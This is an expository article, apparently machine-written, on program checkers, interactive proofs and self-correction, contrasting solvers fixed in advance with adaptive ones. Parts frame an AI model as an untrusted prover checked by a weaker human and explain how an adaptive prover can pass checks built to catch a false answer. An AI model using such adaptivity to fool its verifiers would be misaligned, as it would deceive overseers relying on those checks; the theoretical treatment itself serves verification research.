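# Program checking and interactive proofs with a fixed solver, and what fails when the solver adapts

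## Solvers, checkers and interactive proofs

Program checking and interactive proofs are related subjects in theoretical computer science, both about how a weak party can decide whether to believe a much more powerful one. In the standard situation, a user has a program that answers hard questions quickly but may get some of them wrong. The user does not have the resources to redo the computation, and no general method exists for deciding from a program's code whether it is correct. But the user can ask the program more questions and test its answers. In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave the name "program checker" to an efficient procedure that does this for one answer at a time.

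The same situation arises in AI safety research. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat an AI model as the powerful party and a human as the weak one. One of their examples is a language model that drafts long legal contracts. Judging a draft properly means checking every passage, and having a person do that for each training example would cost far too much.

The solver is the program, prover or AI model whose answers are not trusted. The verifier is the weaker, trusted party that asks the questions and decides whether to accept. Writers on interactive proofs usually call the solver the "prover", and they call a prover that supports a false claim a "cheating" prover. A cheating prover need not intend to deceive, so a program with an ordinary bug can be one.

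### Decision problems and black-box access

Most of the theory concerns decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer for every input. One example is deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic. A graph is a set of numbered points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one can turn it into the other. The complement of a decision problem swaps the yes and no answers, so the complement of this problem has the answer yes when no renumbering works.

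A claim can be much easier to prove than its negation. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can write down the renumbering, and a verifier can check it line by line. There is no similarly obvious proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, and listing every failed renumbering would take far too long.

The verifier has black-box access to the solver, which complexity theorists also call oracle access. It can submit any input and read the answer, but it cannot see how the solver produced that answer. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (Hirahara, 2015) uses an oracle in this way to model a program that may have bugs, so the oracle's answers may be wrong. Chen and colleagues instead use "oracle" for a source that the verifier trusts but can consult only rarely, such as human judgment or a large database, and the untrusted party is the prover.

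### Why the verifier tosses coins

If the verifier's questions are predictable, a conversation with the prover can prove only what a written proof could. Arora and Barak's draft textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* (2006) explains why. When the verifier uses no randomness, the prover can work out every question in advance and write down the whole exchange. The verifier can then read that transcript and confirm that it would have asked those questions and accepted those answers.

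Random questions change this. In the chapter's example, a woman says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, a sceptic pours one of each, tossing a coin to decide which goes on the left, and she then says which is which. Someone who cannot taste the difference still guesses right half the time, but has only about a one in a quadrillion chance of guessing right fifty times in a row.

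Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson used the same idea to prove that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, randomly renumbers its points and sends the result to the solver, which must name the graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough solver can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the solver is wrong half the time, however much computing power it has. After twenty rounds, a false claim has less than one chance in a million of being accepted. The verifier does very little computation and never learns how to tell the graphs apart.

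### Completeness and soundness

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, gave the general definition, which they had first published in 1985. An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier that may toss coins but must finish in polynomial time. That means a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The conversation has to meet two conditions:

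- Completeness: if the claim is true, there is an honest prover that makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

The exact error probabilities hardly matter, because if the verifier runs the conversation many times and takes the majority outcome, both kinds of error shrink exponentially with the number of runs. Goldwasser and colleagues accordingly require much smaller errors from the start. But if the soundness error must be exactly zero, so that the verifier never accepts a false claim, the coins become useless and interactive proofs can establish only what short written proofs already could.

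The probabilities are over the coins tossed during the conversation, and the bounds hold for each input, so a proof system that works on most graphs but fails on a few does not qualify. The definition covers only claims that the answer is yes. Confirming "no" answers as well requires a second interactive proof, for the complement.

### A prover that remembers

Soundness must hold against every prover, and the standard definition allows a prover's answer to depend on all the questions it has received so far. If x is the input and q₁, q₂, … are the questions, the answer to question i has the form A(x, q₁, …, qᵢ). The prover learns about the verifier's coin tosses only through the questions.

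The definition gives the prover this much freedom because the verifier cannot enforce anything stricter. The verifier sees only the prover's messages and cannot tell from them whether the prover consulted a record of earlier ones. If soundness held only against provers without memory, the verifier would have to trust that the prover had none. Under the actual definition, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the verifier can interact with a machine whose program it does not know, and it needs to trust only the randomness of its own coins.

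A solver is fixed if its answer depends only on the current query. Its answer to query qᵢ is then F(qᵢ), where F is the same function for every query. F may be wrong on some queries, or even on all of them. A solver is adaptive if its answer may also depend on earlier queries, stored state or the time of asking.

Memory does not always help a cheating prover. In the graph protocol, each round begins with a new coin toss and a new scrambling. When the graphs are isomorphic, neither the scrambled copy nor a perfect record of the previous nineteen rounds gives any information about the coin, so the solver's chance of guessing it in the twentieth round is still one half. But other protocols lose their soundness completely once the solver can remember a single question.

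### An oracle as a table written in advance

Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, consider a prover that must settle all its possible responses before the questioning starts. Such a prover is an oracle, a table with one answer for every question the verifier might ask. If questions may be up to 100 bits long, the table has 2¹⁰¹ − 1 entries, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Nobody needs to write it out, but every entry must have a definite value before the verifier tosses its first coin. Whoever fills in the table may know the input and the verifier's whole procedure, and may choose the entries to mislead the verifier. Choosing them at random gives the prover no advantage, because the verifier's chance of accepting is then an average over possible tables, and some single table gives a chance at least as high as that average.

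A police interview shows what the verifier gains. Suppose a suspect says that he spent the evening only at home and at the office, and that he was in a different place at each of seven, eight and nine o'clock. The story is false, since he would have needed three places and he names only two. The detective has time for two questions, so she picks two of the three hours at random and asks where he was at each.

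If the suspect wrote his alibi down beforehand, he listed the same place for at least two of the three hours. The detective asks about two such hours with probability at least one third, whichever places he chose. If he improvises, he says "home" to the first question and "office" to the second, and he passes every time. His answer about eight o'clock then depends on whether she asks about it first or second, so his story contains no fixed claim about that hour for her to catch him on.

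In an example this small, a third question would catch the adaptive solver too. But a verifier checking a long computation can't ask every question, because it can read only a tiny part of the table. An adaptive solver needs to be consistent only on the few questions it receives, whereas a fixed table must be consistent everywhere, or a random question may expose a fault.

Whether a solver is fixed or adaptive depends on what counts as a question, because an adaptive solver is itself a fixed function of the whole conversation so far. If the detective's second question were "where were you at eight, given that I have already asked about seven?", the improviser could also write down all his answers in advance. Fortnow and colleagues use this device to turn provers with memory into an oracle, by including the earlier messages in each query. So a table of answers helps the verifier only when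 the verifier can ask a question without the history and rely on getting the same answer whatever order it asks its questions in.

Chen and colleagues run into the same difficulty in their protocols for AI models. They start from an existing kind of proof in which the verifier reads a few places in a long string that has already been written. In their setting, the string records a computation's queries to a trusted source and the replies. The verifier has to ask the prover for the entries it wants to read, and the prover can lie about them. As part of their fix, the prover must send checksums, which are short summaries of the string, before the verifier starts asking for entries. This limits how much the prover can change the string later.

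### Spreading one question over random ones

For some functions, a verifier can replace one question with several random-looking ones. A random self-reduction computes a function f at any input x from its values at other inputs, each uniformly random on its own, though they may be related to each other. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of the definition. For a linear function such as multiplication by a constant modulo a prime, the verifier picks a random r, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts to get f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x).

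The identity applies only when both answers come from the same f. The same is true of self-correction, which uses such reductions to get right answers from a program that is right on most inputs.

### Three classes of problems

Complexity theorists sort decision problems by the resources needed to solve them, and three classes are enough to measure what a fixed solver adds.

- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
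- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, meaning at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input's length.
- NEXP contains, in the informal description of Williams (2011), in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*, the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be verified in exponential time.

A single adaptive prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the "yes" answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE. If the verifier instead questions a table written in advance, it can be convinced of the "yes" answers to exactly the problems in NEXP, which contains PSPACE. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund attribute all of this apparently huge increase to a "seemingly slight" difference, which is that the table is fixed in advance while a prover can base its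 answers on earlier questions.

Real programs keep state between calls, and the black-box model allows them to use it. Which guarantees about a solver's answers require the solver to be a fixed function, and what can replace that assumption when it may not hold?

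## Blum and Kannan's checkers and the equivalence theorem

Program checking began as an alternative to verification and testing. Verification means proving mathematically that a program is right on every input, which is very hard for a large program. Testing means running the program on sample inputs and looking for mistakes, but a program that passes every test may still fail on the next input. In 1988 Blum proposed checking each answer as the program produces it, rather than the program itself. Blum and Kannan (1989) developed the idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, and Blum and Kannan (1995) published the full version under the same title in the *Journal of the ACM*.

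Kompella and Adleman (1991) point out in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* that checking an answer also tests whatever produced it, including the hardware and the operating system. The same checker works for every program meant to solve the problem, so a user can switch programs without changing the checker. Checking requires extra computation for every answer.

Some answers are easy to check because they come with evidence. Suppose a program answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. A user can confirm that 6 divides both numbers, but this does not rule out a larger common divisor. In an extended version of the problem, the program must also supply two multipliers, here −1 and 3, such that (−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. Arvind and Torán (1996), in *A nonadaptive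 NC Checker for Permutation Group Intersection*, recount that Blum and Kannan gave a fast parallel checker for the extended problem in only a few lines. Blum and Kannan left open whether the original problem has one, and the parallel checker that eventually settled the question relied on much harder number theory.

A program for a decision problem returns only yes or no, so its checker usually has to get evidence that the answer is correct by running the program on other inputs.

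### The definition of a checker

Let π be a computational problem and write π(x) for the right answer on input x. Let P be any program that halts on every input, and write P(x) for its answer. A checker for π is a randomized procedure C that takes an input x and a positive whole number k, called the confidence parameter, and may run P on x and on other inputs. It outputs either CORRECT or BUGGY. Blum's original definition, which Kompella and Adleman reproduce, sets two conditions:

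- If P(y) = π(y) for every input y, then C outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
- If P(x) ≠ π(x), then C outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

The probabilities are over C's coin tosses. With k = 20, each kind of error has probability less than one in a million. The bounds hold for every program and every input, so the user does not have to assume that bugs are rare or randomly placed.

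Neither condition covers a program that is right on x but wrong on some other input. C may then output either CORRECT, which means that P(x) is right, or BUGGY, which means that P has a bug somewhere, because both are true of this program. A user may therefore have to discard a correct answer because of a bug elsewhere.

The definition has to allow either output when P is right on x but wrong on other inputs. If a checker for a decision problem had to output CORRECT whenever P(x) was right, however bad P's other answers were, a user could run it on a program that answers yes to everything. The checker would then output CORRECT when the true answer on x is yes and BUGGY when it is no, so it would be solving the problem by itself.

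A trivial checker could also meet both conditions by running a correct program of its own and comparing the answers. To rule this out, Kompella and Adleman require a checker's running time, not counting the time P takes, to grow more slowly than that of any program for the problem. If nobody knows how fast the fastest possible program is, they compare the checker with the fastest known program. The rule also makes a checker less likely to repeat the program's mistake, because the checker doesn't have time to redo the calculation.

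Kompella and Adleman's own checker is for modular exponentiation, the calculation of aᵇ mod m on which RSA encryption depends. The number of multiplications in the fastest method they knew is proportional to the number of digits in b, while the number in the checker grows only with the logarithms of the numbers of digits in b and m. The checker uses fewer multiplications only when the inputs are very large. It repeats its first set of tests 11k times at each of about log log b levels. For a 2,048-bit exponent and k = 20, that comes to 2,420 repetitions with at least six multiplications each, or at least 14,520 multiplications. Computing the power directly takes about 4,000 at most.

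For the equivalence theorem, the checker must run in time polynomial in k and the length of x, counting each call to P as one step.

The notation P(x) implies a fixed solver, because it allows only one answer to each question. Bellare and Goldwasser (1992), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, make this explicit by defining a program as a deterministic machine that halts on all inputs and describing programs as independent of history. Extending checkers to programs with memory requires a different definition.

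### A checker for graph isomorphism

In 1989 nobody had a polynomial-time program for graph isomorphism, so a polynomial-time checker for it counted as fast. The checker first runs P to test whether two graphs G and H, each with n points, are isomorphic. Its next step depends on P's output.

Suppose P answers yes. The checker then uses P to search for a renumbering that turns G into H, one point at a time. It labels point 1 of G by attaching n new points, each joined only to point 1, and labels some point of H in the same way. A labelled point has more lines than any unlabelled one, so any isomorphism between the enlarged graphs must map one labelled point to the other. The checker runs P on the enlarged graphs. If P answers no, the checker moves the label in H to another point and runs P again. If P answers yes, the checker keeps both labels and goes on to point 2, this time attaching 2n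 new points so that the second label differs from the first, and so on through the graph.

If P is fully correct, the search finds a partner for every point. With ten points this takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 questions, although there are more than 3.6 million possible renumberings. The checker then compares the graphs line by line under the resulting renumbering and outputs CORRECT if everything matches. It outputs BUGGY if anything differs or if P rejected every possible partner for some point. When G and H are not isomorphic, no renumbering can pass the final comparison, whatever P answered during the search, so the checker never accepts a false claim that they are isomorphic.

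Now suppose P answers no. The checker plays k rounds of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's game with one change. In each round, it flips a secret coin and makes a scrambled copy K of G if the coin lands heads, or of H if it lands tails. P only decides whether two graphs are isomorphic, not which graph K came from, so the checker runs P on G and K. The expected answer is yes after heads and no after tails. The checker outputs BUGGY if any answer is unexpected and CORRECT if all k answers are as expected.

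A fully correct program whose "no" was right gives the expected answer every time. If the "no" was wrong, G and H are isomorphic, and K has the same distribution after heads as after tails. Let q be the probability that P answers yes when the checker asks about G and K. Since K carries no information about the coin, q is also the same in both cases, and the probability that P passes the round is

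½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½.

After k rounds, the wrong answer survives with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

This calculation holds even if P is not fixed. An adaptive solver's value of q may change from round to round, but as in the original protocol, earlier rounds give it no information about the new coin flip, so it still passes each round with probability ½. The search for a renumbering is also safe against an adaptive solver, because the final comparison doesn't depend on how the solver chose its answers.

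### Two restrictions on the prover

The graph isomorphism checker consists of two interactive proofs, one for each answer, with the program in the role of the prover. Blum and Kannan identified the kind of interactive proof that corresponds to checkers in general and called it function-restricted. Bellare and Goldwasser use an equivalent definition, and they describe its verifier as a checker for yes instances. A decision problem L has a function-restricted interactive proof if there is a randomized polynomial-time verifier V that asks only instances of L and satisfies two conditions:

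- Completeness: if the right answer on x is yes, V accepts with probability at least 2/3 when every question gets the right answer for L.
- Soundness: if the right answer on x is no, then for every function A, V accepts with probability at most 1/3 when A supplies the answers.

This differs from the ordinary definition of an interactive proof in two ways. Completeness is harder to achieve because the honest prover may only answer instances of L, and soundness is easier because the cheating prover must be a fixed solver.

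| Kind of proof | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof | Any prover | Any prover, including an adaptive one |
| Proof by a table written in advance | Any table | Any table |
| Competitive interactive proof | Efficient, given right answers to instances of L | Any prover, including an adaptive one |
| Function-restricted interactive proof | Right answers to instances of L | Any fixed solver |

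The problem of recognizing squares in modular arithmetic shows how the first restriction can limit a prover. A number x that shares no factor with N is a square modulo N if, for some number y, x and y² leave the same remainder on division by N. Modulo 15, for example, 4 is a square and 7 is not. A prover can show that x is a square by giving the verifier y. But for large N, finding y is as hard as factoring N, and the honest prover here can only answer whether a given number is a square. Bellare and Goldwasser knew of no way for such a prover to convince the verifier. Every interactive proof they had seen for the general problem required the prover to factor N.

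It is easier to prove the opposite claim, that x is not a square. The verifier picks a random r and tosses a coin to decide whether to send r² or xr². If x is not a square, r² is a square and xr² is not, so a prover that can recognize squares can always tell which one was sent. If x is a square, both are random squares and the prover has to guess. Memory doesn't help a cheating prover, for the same reason as in the graph game.

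The second restriction leaves the verifier fewer provers to guard against, so a proof may be sound against every fixed solver even though an adaptive one can defeat it.

Bellare and Goldwasser did not want this second restriction because they were asking whether proving a claim takes more power than deciding whether it is true. For that question, a proof must convince a verifier that assumes nothing about the prover. They defined competitive interactive proofs, which limit only the honest prover. That prover must run in polynomial time but may consult an oracle that answers instances of L correctly.

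Every competitive proof can be turned into a function-restricted one. The verifier runs the honest prover's program itself and sends the solver only the program's oracle queries. If a function A answers them, the honest program combined with A is one possible cheating prover, and the competitive proof is sound against all cheating provers.

### The equivalence theorem

Blum and Kannan proved that a decision problem has a checker exactly when both the problem and its complement have function-restricted interactive proofs. (This is for problems that some program can solve. If no correct program exists, a checker could satisfy the definition by always outputting BUGGY.)

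One direction starts from a checker C for a problem L and builds a verifier for the claim that the answer on x is yes:

1. Ask the solver about x, and reject if it answers no.
2. If it answers yes, run C on x and let the solver answer all of C's questions.
3. Accept if C outputs CORRECT.

To prove completeness, suppose the claim is true and the solver answers every instance of L correctly. The solver passes the first step. In the second step, C is checking a correct program, so it outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The honest prover stays within its limit because C asks only about instances of L.

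For soundness, suppose the claim is false and a function A supplies the answers. If A(x) is no, the verifier rejects at once. If A(x) is yes, then A is wrong on x, so C outputs CORRECT with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. The checker's definition covers only programs, but this bound holds for any function A. C has time to ask only questions up to some maximum length, so a program that stores a finite list of A's answers could replace A without changing C's behavior.

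The soundness argument requires a fixed solver because it assumes that C examines the same function that answered yes in the first step. An adaptive solver can violate this assumption by storing just one question. It answers yes the first time the verifier asks about x and gives correct answers from then on, including no if C queries x again. C receives only correct answers and outputs CORRECT, so the verifier accepts a false claim almost every time.

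In the graph isomorphism version of the attack, the two graphs are not isomorphic, but the solver first answers that they are. When the checker C starts and asks the same question, the solver answers no. C plays its k rounds, finds nothing wrong and outputs CORRECT, which is true of the second answer, but the verifier takes it to be about the first. The verifier can prevent this by storing the first answer and giving it to C whenever C asks about x. This is enough for graph isomorphism, because each half of the checker is sound against an adaptive solver. For other problems, the solver may still be able to adapt its answers to the rest of C's questions.

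The verifier for the complement is the same, except that yes and no are exchanged. Its questions are still instances of L, and exchanging yes and no in each answer gives the answer for the complement.

The other direction starts from two function-restricted proofs, one with a verifier V₁ for the claim that the answer is yes and one with a verifier V₀ for the claim that it is no. The definition allows each an error probability of 1/3. The checker can bring this below 2⁻ᵏ by running the verifier about 13k times with fresh coins and taking the majority outcome. Given a program P, an input x and the parameter k, it works as follows:

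1. Run P on x.
2. If the answer is yes, run V₁ on x, and if it is no, run V₀ on x, repeating either one as above. P answers all the questions, with yes and no exchanged when V₀ is asking.
3. Output CORRECT if the majority of the runs accept, and BUGGY otherwise.

If P is correct on every input, then the claim that V₁ or V₀ is testing is true and P gives the honest prover's answers, so the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. This step depends on the limit on the honest prover, because the user has only a program for L. If the honest prover had to factor numbers or write out long proofs, even a perfect program for L could not take its place, and the checker would reject that program.

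Suppose instead that P is wrong on x. Then the claim under test is false, and P supplies the answers. Since P is a fixed function, it is one of the functions A in the soundness condition, so the probability that a majority of the runs accept is at most 2⁻ᵏ. The proofs are only required to be sound against fixed solvers, so this argument gives no bound if the answers within a run come from an adaptive solver.

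Arvind and Torán state a version of this second direction for ordinary interactive proofs, which are sound against every prover. If a problem and its complement both have such proofs, with honest provers that run in polynomial time when given correct answers to the problem, then the problem has a polynomial-time checker. Graph isomorphism is one such problem. The construction is the same, but the checker is also sound against adaptive solvers, as long as the user keeps the answer from the first step and takes CORRECT to refer to that answer. Bellare and Goldwasser did not know whether every problem with a checker has interactive proofs of this stronger kind.

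### Which problems have checkers

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Arvind and Torán note that the complete problems for PSPACE have polynomial-time checkers. The honest prover in an interactive proof for a PSPACE problem needs only a polynomial amount of memory to compute its messages, so computing a message is itself a PSPACE task. The verifier can therefore translate this task into instances of the complete problem and ask for the answers to those. The same argument covers "no" answers because PSPACE also contains the complement of each of its problems. Complete problems for EXP have checkers too.

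Richard Beigel proved that if one complete problem in a class has a checker, they all do. Suppose problems L₁ and L₂ can each be solved in polynomial time given correct answers to the other, and L₁ has a checker. To check a program P for L₂ on input x, the new checker solves x by asking questions about L₁. It answers each one by translating it into questions for P, and runs the L₁ checker on the answer before using it. If every answer passes and the result agrees with P(x), the new checker outputs CORRECT. If P(x) is wrong, then either one of the answers to L₁ is wrong, which the L₁ checker almost certainly detects, or they are all right and the result disagrees with P(x). Hirahara adapts this argument to a setting with two oracles, at least one of which is always right.

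Satisfiability is the best-known complete problem for NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short written proofs. It asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A "yes" answer is easy to prove, but no proof of the right kind is known for a "no" answer. If a program answers yes, the checker sets the first variable to true and asks the program whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. If the program answers no, the checker sets the variable to false instead. It repeats this for each variable, then tests the complete assignment directly, much as the graph checker tests a renumbering.

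In every interactive proof for "no" answers that Bellare and Goldwasser knew of, the prover must at least be able to count a formula's satisfying assignments. A program that only decides whether a formula is satisfiable can't serve as that prover. When Hirahara wrote in 2015, it was still unknown whether NP-complete problems have checkers.

Bellare and Goldwasser showed that some problems in NP have no checker, assuming that some problem whose solutions can be verified in doubly exponential time cannot be solved in doubly exponential time by a randomized algorithm. Doubly exponential time means at most 2 to the power of c·2ⁿ steps for some constant c and inputs of length n. Under this assumption, NP contains a problem L that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm solves and that has extremely few "yes" instances. An easily computed list contains all of them and has only about log n entries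 of length at most n.

Suppose L had a function-restricted interactive proof, with the error reduced to 2⁻ⁿ for inputs of length n. Any question that is not on the list has the answer no. The number of questions on the list that the verifier can ask grows like log n, so there are only polynomially many ways to answer them. A computer without any solver can therefore try every combination of answers, run the verifier on each, and accept if any run accepts. If the right answer on x is yes, one combination is entirely right, and the verifier almost certainly accepts it. If the right answer is no, the verifier accepts each combination with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance that it accepts any of the polynomially many combinations is still very small. The computer would then solve L in randomized polynomial time, which contradicts the choice of L. Hence L has no function-restricted proof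 and, by the equivalence theorem, no checker.

Bellare and Goldwasser constructed this L for the purpose. They proposed recognizing squares modulo N as a natural problem in NP that might lack a competitive interactive proof, but they found such a proof for the special case where N is a product of a known, constant number of distinct odd primes. Kompella and Adleman already had a checker for this case, but it relied on the program's answers not depending on earlier queries, so it did not give a proof that holds against an adaptive solver.

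The new proof turns a claim that x is a square into several claims that other numbers are not squares. When N has two prime factors, the numbers that share no factor with N fall into four classes of equal size, one of them the squares. The product of two numbers is a square exactly when both are in the same class. Modulo 15, the classes are {1, 4}, {2, 8}, {7, 13} and {11, 14}. The prover first supplies one number from each of the three classes of non-squares, say 2, 7 and 11. It proves that none of these numbers, and no product of two of them, is a square, which shows that they come from three different classes. It then multiplies x by each of the three and proves that none of the results is a square. For x = 4 the results are 8, 13 and 14, all non-squares, so 4 isn't in any of the three classes and must be a square. For x = 13 the proof fails, because the second result is 13 × 7 = 91, which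 leaves remainder 1, a square.

The honest prover can find suitable numbers by random trial. Three random numbers have the required property with probability 6/64, or about 9%, and the prover can test them using only correct answers to questions about squares. The proof consists of nine claims that a number is not a square, and the verifier can test each of them with the coin-tossing protocol, which is sound against adaptive solvers. So the fixed-solver assumption is unnecessary in this special case. Bellare and Goldwasser left open the general case, in which N can have any number of prime factors.

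## Self-correction and how an adaptive solver defeats it

When a checker outputs BUGGY, the user learns that the program has a fault but still has no answer. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to get correct answers from a faulty program, as long as it is right on most inputs. They presented the method at the 1990 Symposium on Theory of Computing and published the journal version in 1993. Richard Lipton did parallel work on polynomials.

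The method first uses a self-tester to check whether the program is wrong too often. A self-corrector then uses the program to compute the function at the user's input. Both call only the program itself.

### Correcting a linear function

A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all inputs x and y. On the whole numbers modulo m, the linear functions are multiplications by a constant, such as f(x) = 7x mod 101. This function is easy to compute, but some harder functions have the same structure. Modular exponentiation with a fixed base, for example, turns sums of exponents into products.

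Suppose a program P for f gives wrong answers on a fraction ε of inputs. If the user asks for P(x), x may be one of the bad inputs, and asking again produces the same wrong answer. The self-corrector instead uses the random self-reduction for linear functions. In each round it picks a new random r and computes P(x + r) − P(r). After the last round it outputs the most common value.

If both answers in a round are right, the difference is f(x). The input r is uniform by choice. The input x + r is uniform as well, because for every value v exactly one choice of r, namely v − x, makes x + r equal to v. Each answer is therefore wrong with probability ε, and

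Pr[the round gives a wrong value] ≤ Pr[P(x + r) is wrong] + Pr[P(r) is wrong] = 2ε.

The two questions are closely related, but this step does not require them to be independent, because the probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

For example, suppose P computes 7x mod 101 wrongly on five inputs, one of which is x = 30. Then P(30) is always wrong. A round of the self-corrector can fail only if r or 30 + r is one of the five bad inputs, which happens for at most ten of the 101 possible values of r.

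Repeating the round makes failure much rarer. The values of r are independent and P is fixed, so the rounds fail independently of each other. With ε = 0.05, each round fails with probability at most 0.1. If the user runs 21 rounds, a wrong value can win only if at least 11 of them fail, and the probability of that is at most

Σ C(21, j) · 0.1ʲ · 0.9²¹⁻ʲ, summed from j = 11 to 21,

which is about 1.4 in a million. With 41 rounds it is less than 4 in a hundred billion.

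The bound is useful only if 2ε is less than one half. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) starts with a program that computes remainders and is wrong on a fifth of its inputs, so a round may fail with probability 2/5. A majority vote over enough rounds is still likely to be right, but the user may need several hundred rounds to reduce the risk of a wrong answer to one in a million.

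Other functions need more calls per round. To multiply x and y modulo R, the self-corrector randomly splits x into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, calls the program for each of the four products, and adds the results. With four calls per round, the program has to be more accurate. If it is wrong on at most 1/16 of the inputs, a round fails with probability at most 1/4.

Lipton's reduction covers every polynomial p of degree d over a finite field with more than d + 1 elements, in any number of variables. The self-corrector picks a random direction r and asks for the values at x + r, x + 2r, …, x + (d + 1)r. Along this line p behaves like a polynomial of degree at most d in one variable, so d + 1 values determine it, including its value at x. For a polynomial of degree 2 the formula is

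p(x) = 3p(x + r) − 3p(x + 2r) + p(x + 3r).

A round fails with probability at most (d + 1)ε. For some functions, the number of questions cannot be reduced. In *The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions*, Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues use polynomials of degree at most k to construct a function that has a random self-reduction with k + 1 questions but none with k.

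A function without such a formula can't be corrected this way, and for decades researchers had to find the formulas by hand. Erata and colleagues built a program, Bitween, that samples a function's values and fits equations to them. It found the first known reduction for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is common in neural networks. If u = σ(x + r) and v = σ(r), then σ(x) = u(1 − v)/(u + v − 2uv). On a benchmark of 80 functions, Bitween found reductions for 43, and for 64 when language models proposed the queries.

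### The linearity test

The self-corrector's guarantee depends on ε, which the user does not know. Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof of Correctness*, distinguish two ways to test a program as a whole. A self-tester must pass a program that is right everywhere and fail one that is wrong on at least a chosen fraction of the inputs. It may do either for programs in between. A property tester decides only whether P is close to some function of a given kind, such as a linear function.

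Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's linearity test is a property tester. Given a fixed program P, it picks x and y at random and rejects if P(x) + P(y) ≠ P(x + y). The user can estimate the probability of rejection, δ, by repeating the test. *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that if δ is below 1/16, then P differs from some linear function on at most a fraction 2δ of the inputs. For example, a program that fails 2% of the tests differs from some linear function on at most 4% of the inputs.

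The proof considers the self-corrector's output for every possible random choice. For each x, let g(x) be the most common value of P(x + z) − P(z) over all inputs z. The aim is to show that g is linear and that P is close to g.

1. Averaged over all x, a fraction δ of the votes go against P(x). So at most a fraction 8δ of the inputs, which is less than half, can have 1/8 or more of their votes against P(x). Call the other inputs good. If x is good, then g(x) = P(x), and more than 7/8 of the votes are for g(x).
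2. Let x and y be good, and pick z at random. Then P(x + y + z) − P(y + z) = g(x) except with probability below 1/8, and P(y + z) − P(z) = g(y) except with probability below 1/8. Adding the two equations cancels P(y + z) and leaves P(x + y + z) − P(z) = g(x) + g(y). This holds for more than 3/4 of all z, so g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y).
3. For any x at all, pick y at random. Then y and x − y are both uniform, and each fails to be good with probability below one half, so for some y both are good. By step 2, more than 3/4 of the votes at x are for a single value.
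4. Since this is true of every input, the argument in step 2 now works for any x and y, with 1/4 in place of 1/8. More than half of the votes at x + y are for g(x) + g(y), so g is linear everywhere.
5. Wherever P(x) differs from g(x), more than half of the votes go against P(x). The average is δ, so this happens on at most a fraction 2δ of the inputs.

The proof relies on a fixed solver in Step 2. P(y + z) appears in two comparisons, one with x + y + z and the other with z, and the two terms cancel only if P gives the same answer to y + z in both. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026), which carries out the proof in a formal logical theory, makes this assumption visible by representing the solver as a single circuit C. It uses C for every answer, both in proving that the corrected value at each input is unique and in proving that the corrected values are linear.

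Some limit on δ is necessary, as Don Coppersmith's example in the MIT notes shows. His function takes a whole number x modulo a large power of 3 and returns 0, 1 or −1 when x leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2, respectively, on division by 3. The test rejects it only when x and y both leave remainder 1 or both leave remainder 2, which happens with probability 2/9. Yet the function differs from every linear function on at least two thirds of the inputs.

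The test also does not identify which linear function P is close to. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) notes that there are 2ⁿ linear functions from n-bit inputs to one-bit outputs. A user who specifically wants multiplication by 7 can add what Warmbrand calls a neighbor test, which checks that P(z + 1) = P(z) + 7 for random z.

According to Warmbrand, a self-tester for modular multiplication runs about 17,500 linearity tests and 490 neighbor tests, or roughly 53,500 calls to the program, to keep the risk of a wrong verdict below one in a million. It passes programs that are wrong on at most 1/864 of the inputs and fails those that are wrong on at least 1/16. The user runs the self-test once and relies on the result for every later answer, each of which takes 166 rounds of four calls to correct.

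Devadas and Rubinfeld test multiplication by a constant b on ordinary n-bit integers, where sums can become too long to be inputs. When a sum reaches 2ⁿ, the tester subtracts 2ⁿ from it and compensates by adding b · 2ⁿ, which it gets by shifting the digits of b. If a program is wrong on at least one input in eight, 96 tests on pairs that add up to 2ⁿ and about 709 tests on random splits detect this with probability at least 3/4. The proof assigns each input x a single discrepancy, P(x) − bx, and compares the number of inputs with positive discrepancies to the number with negative ones. An adaptive solver has no single discrepancy for each input, because its answer to x may depend on the verifier's other questions.

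### Recovering the hidden input

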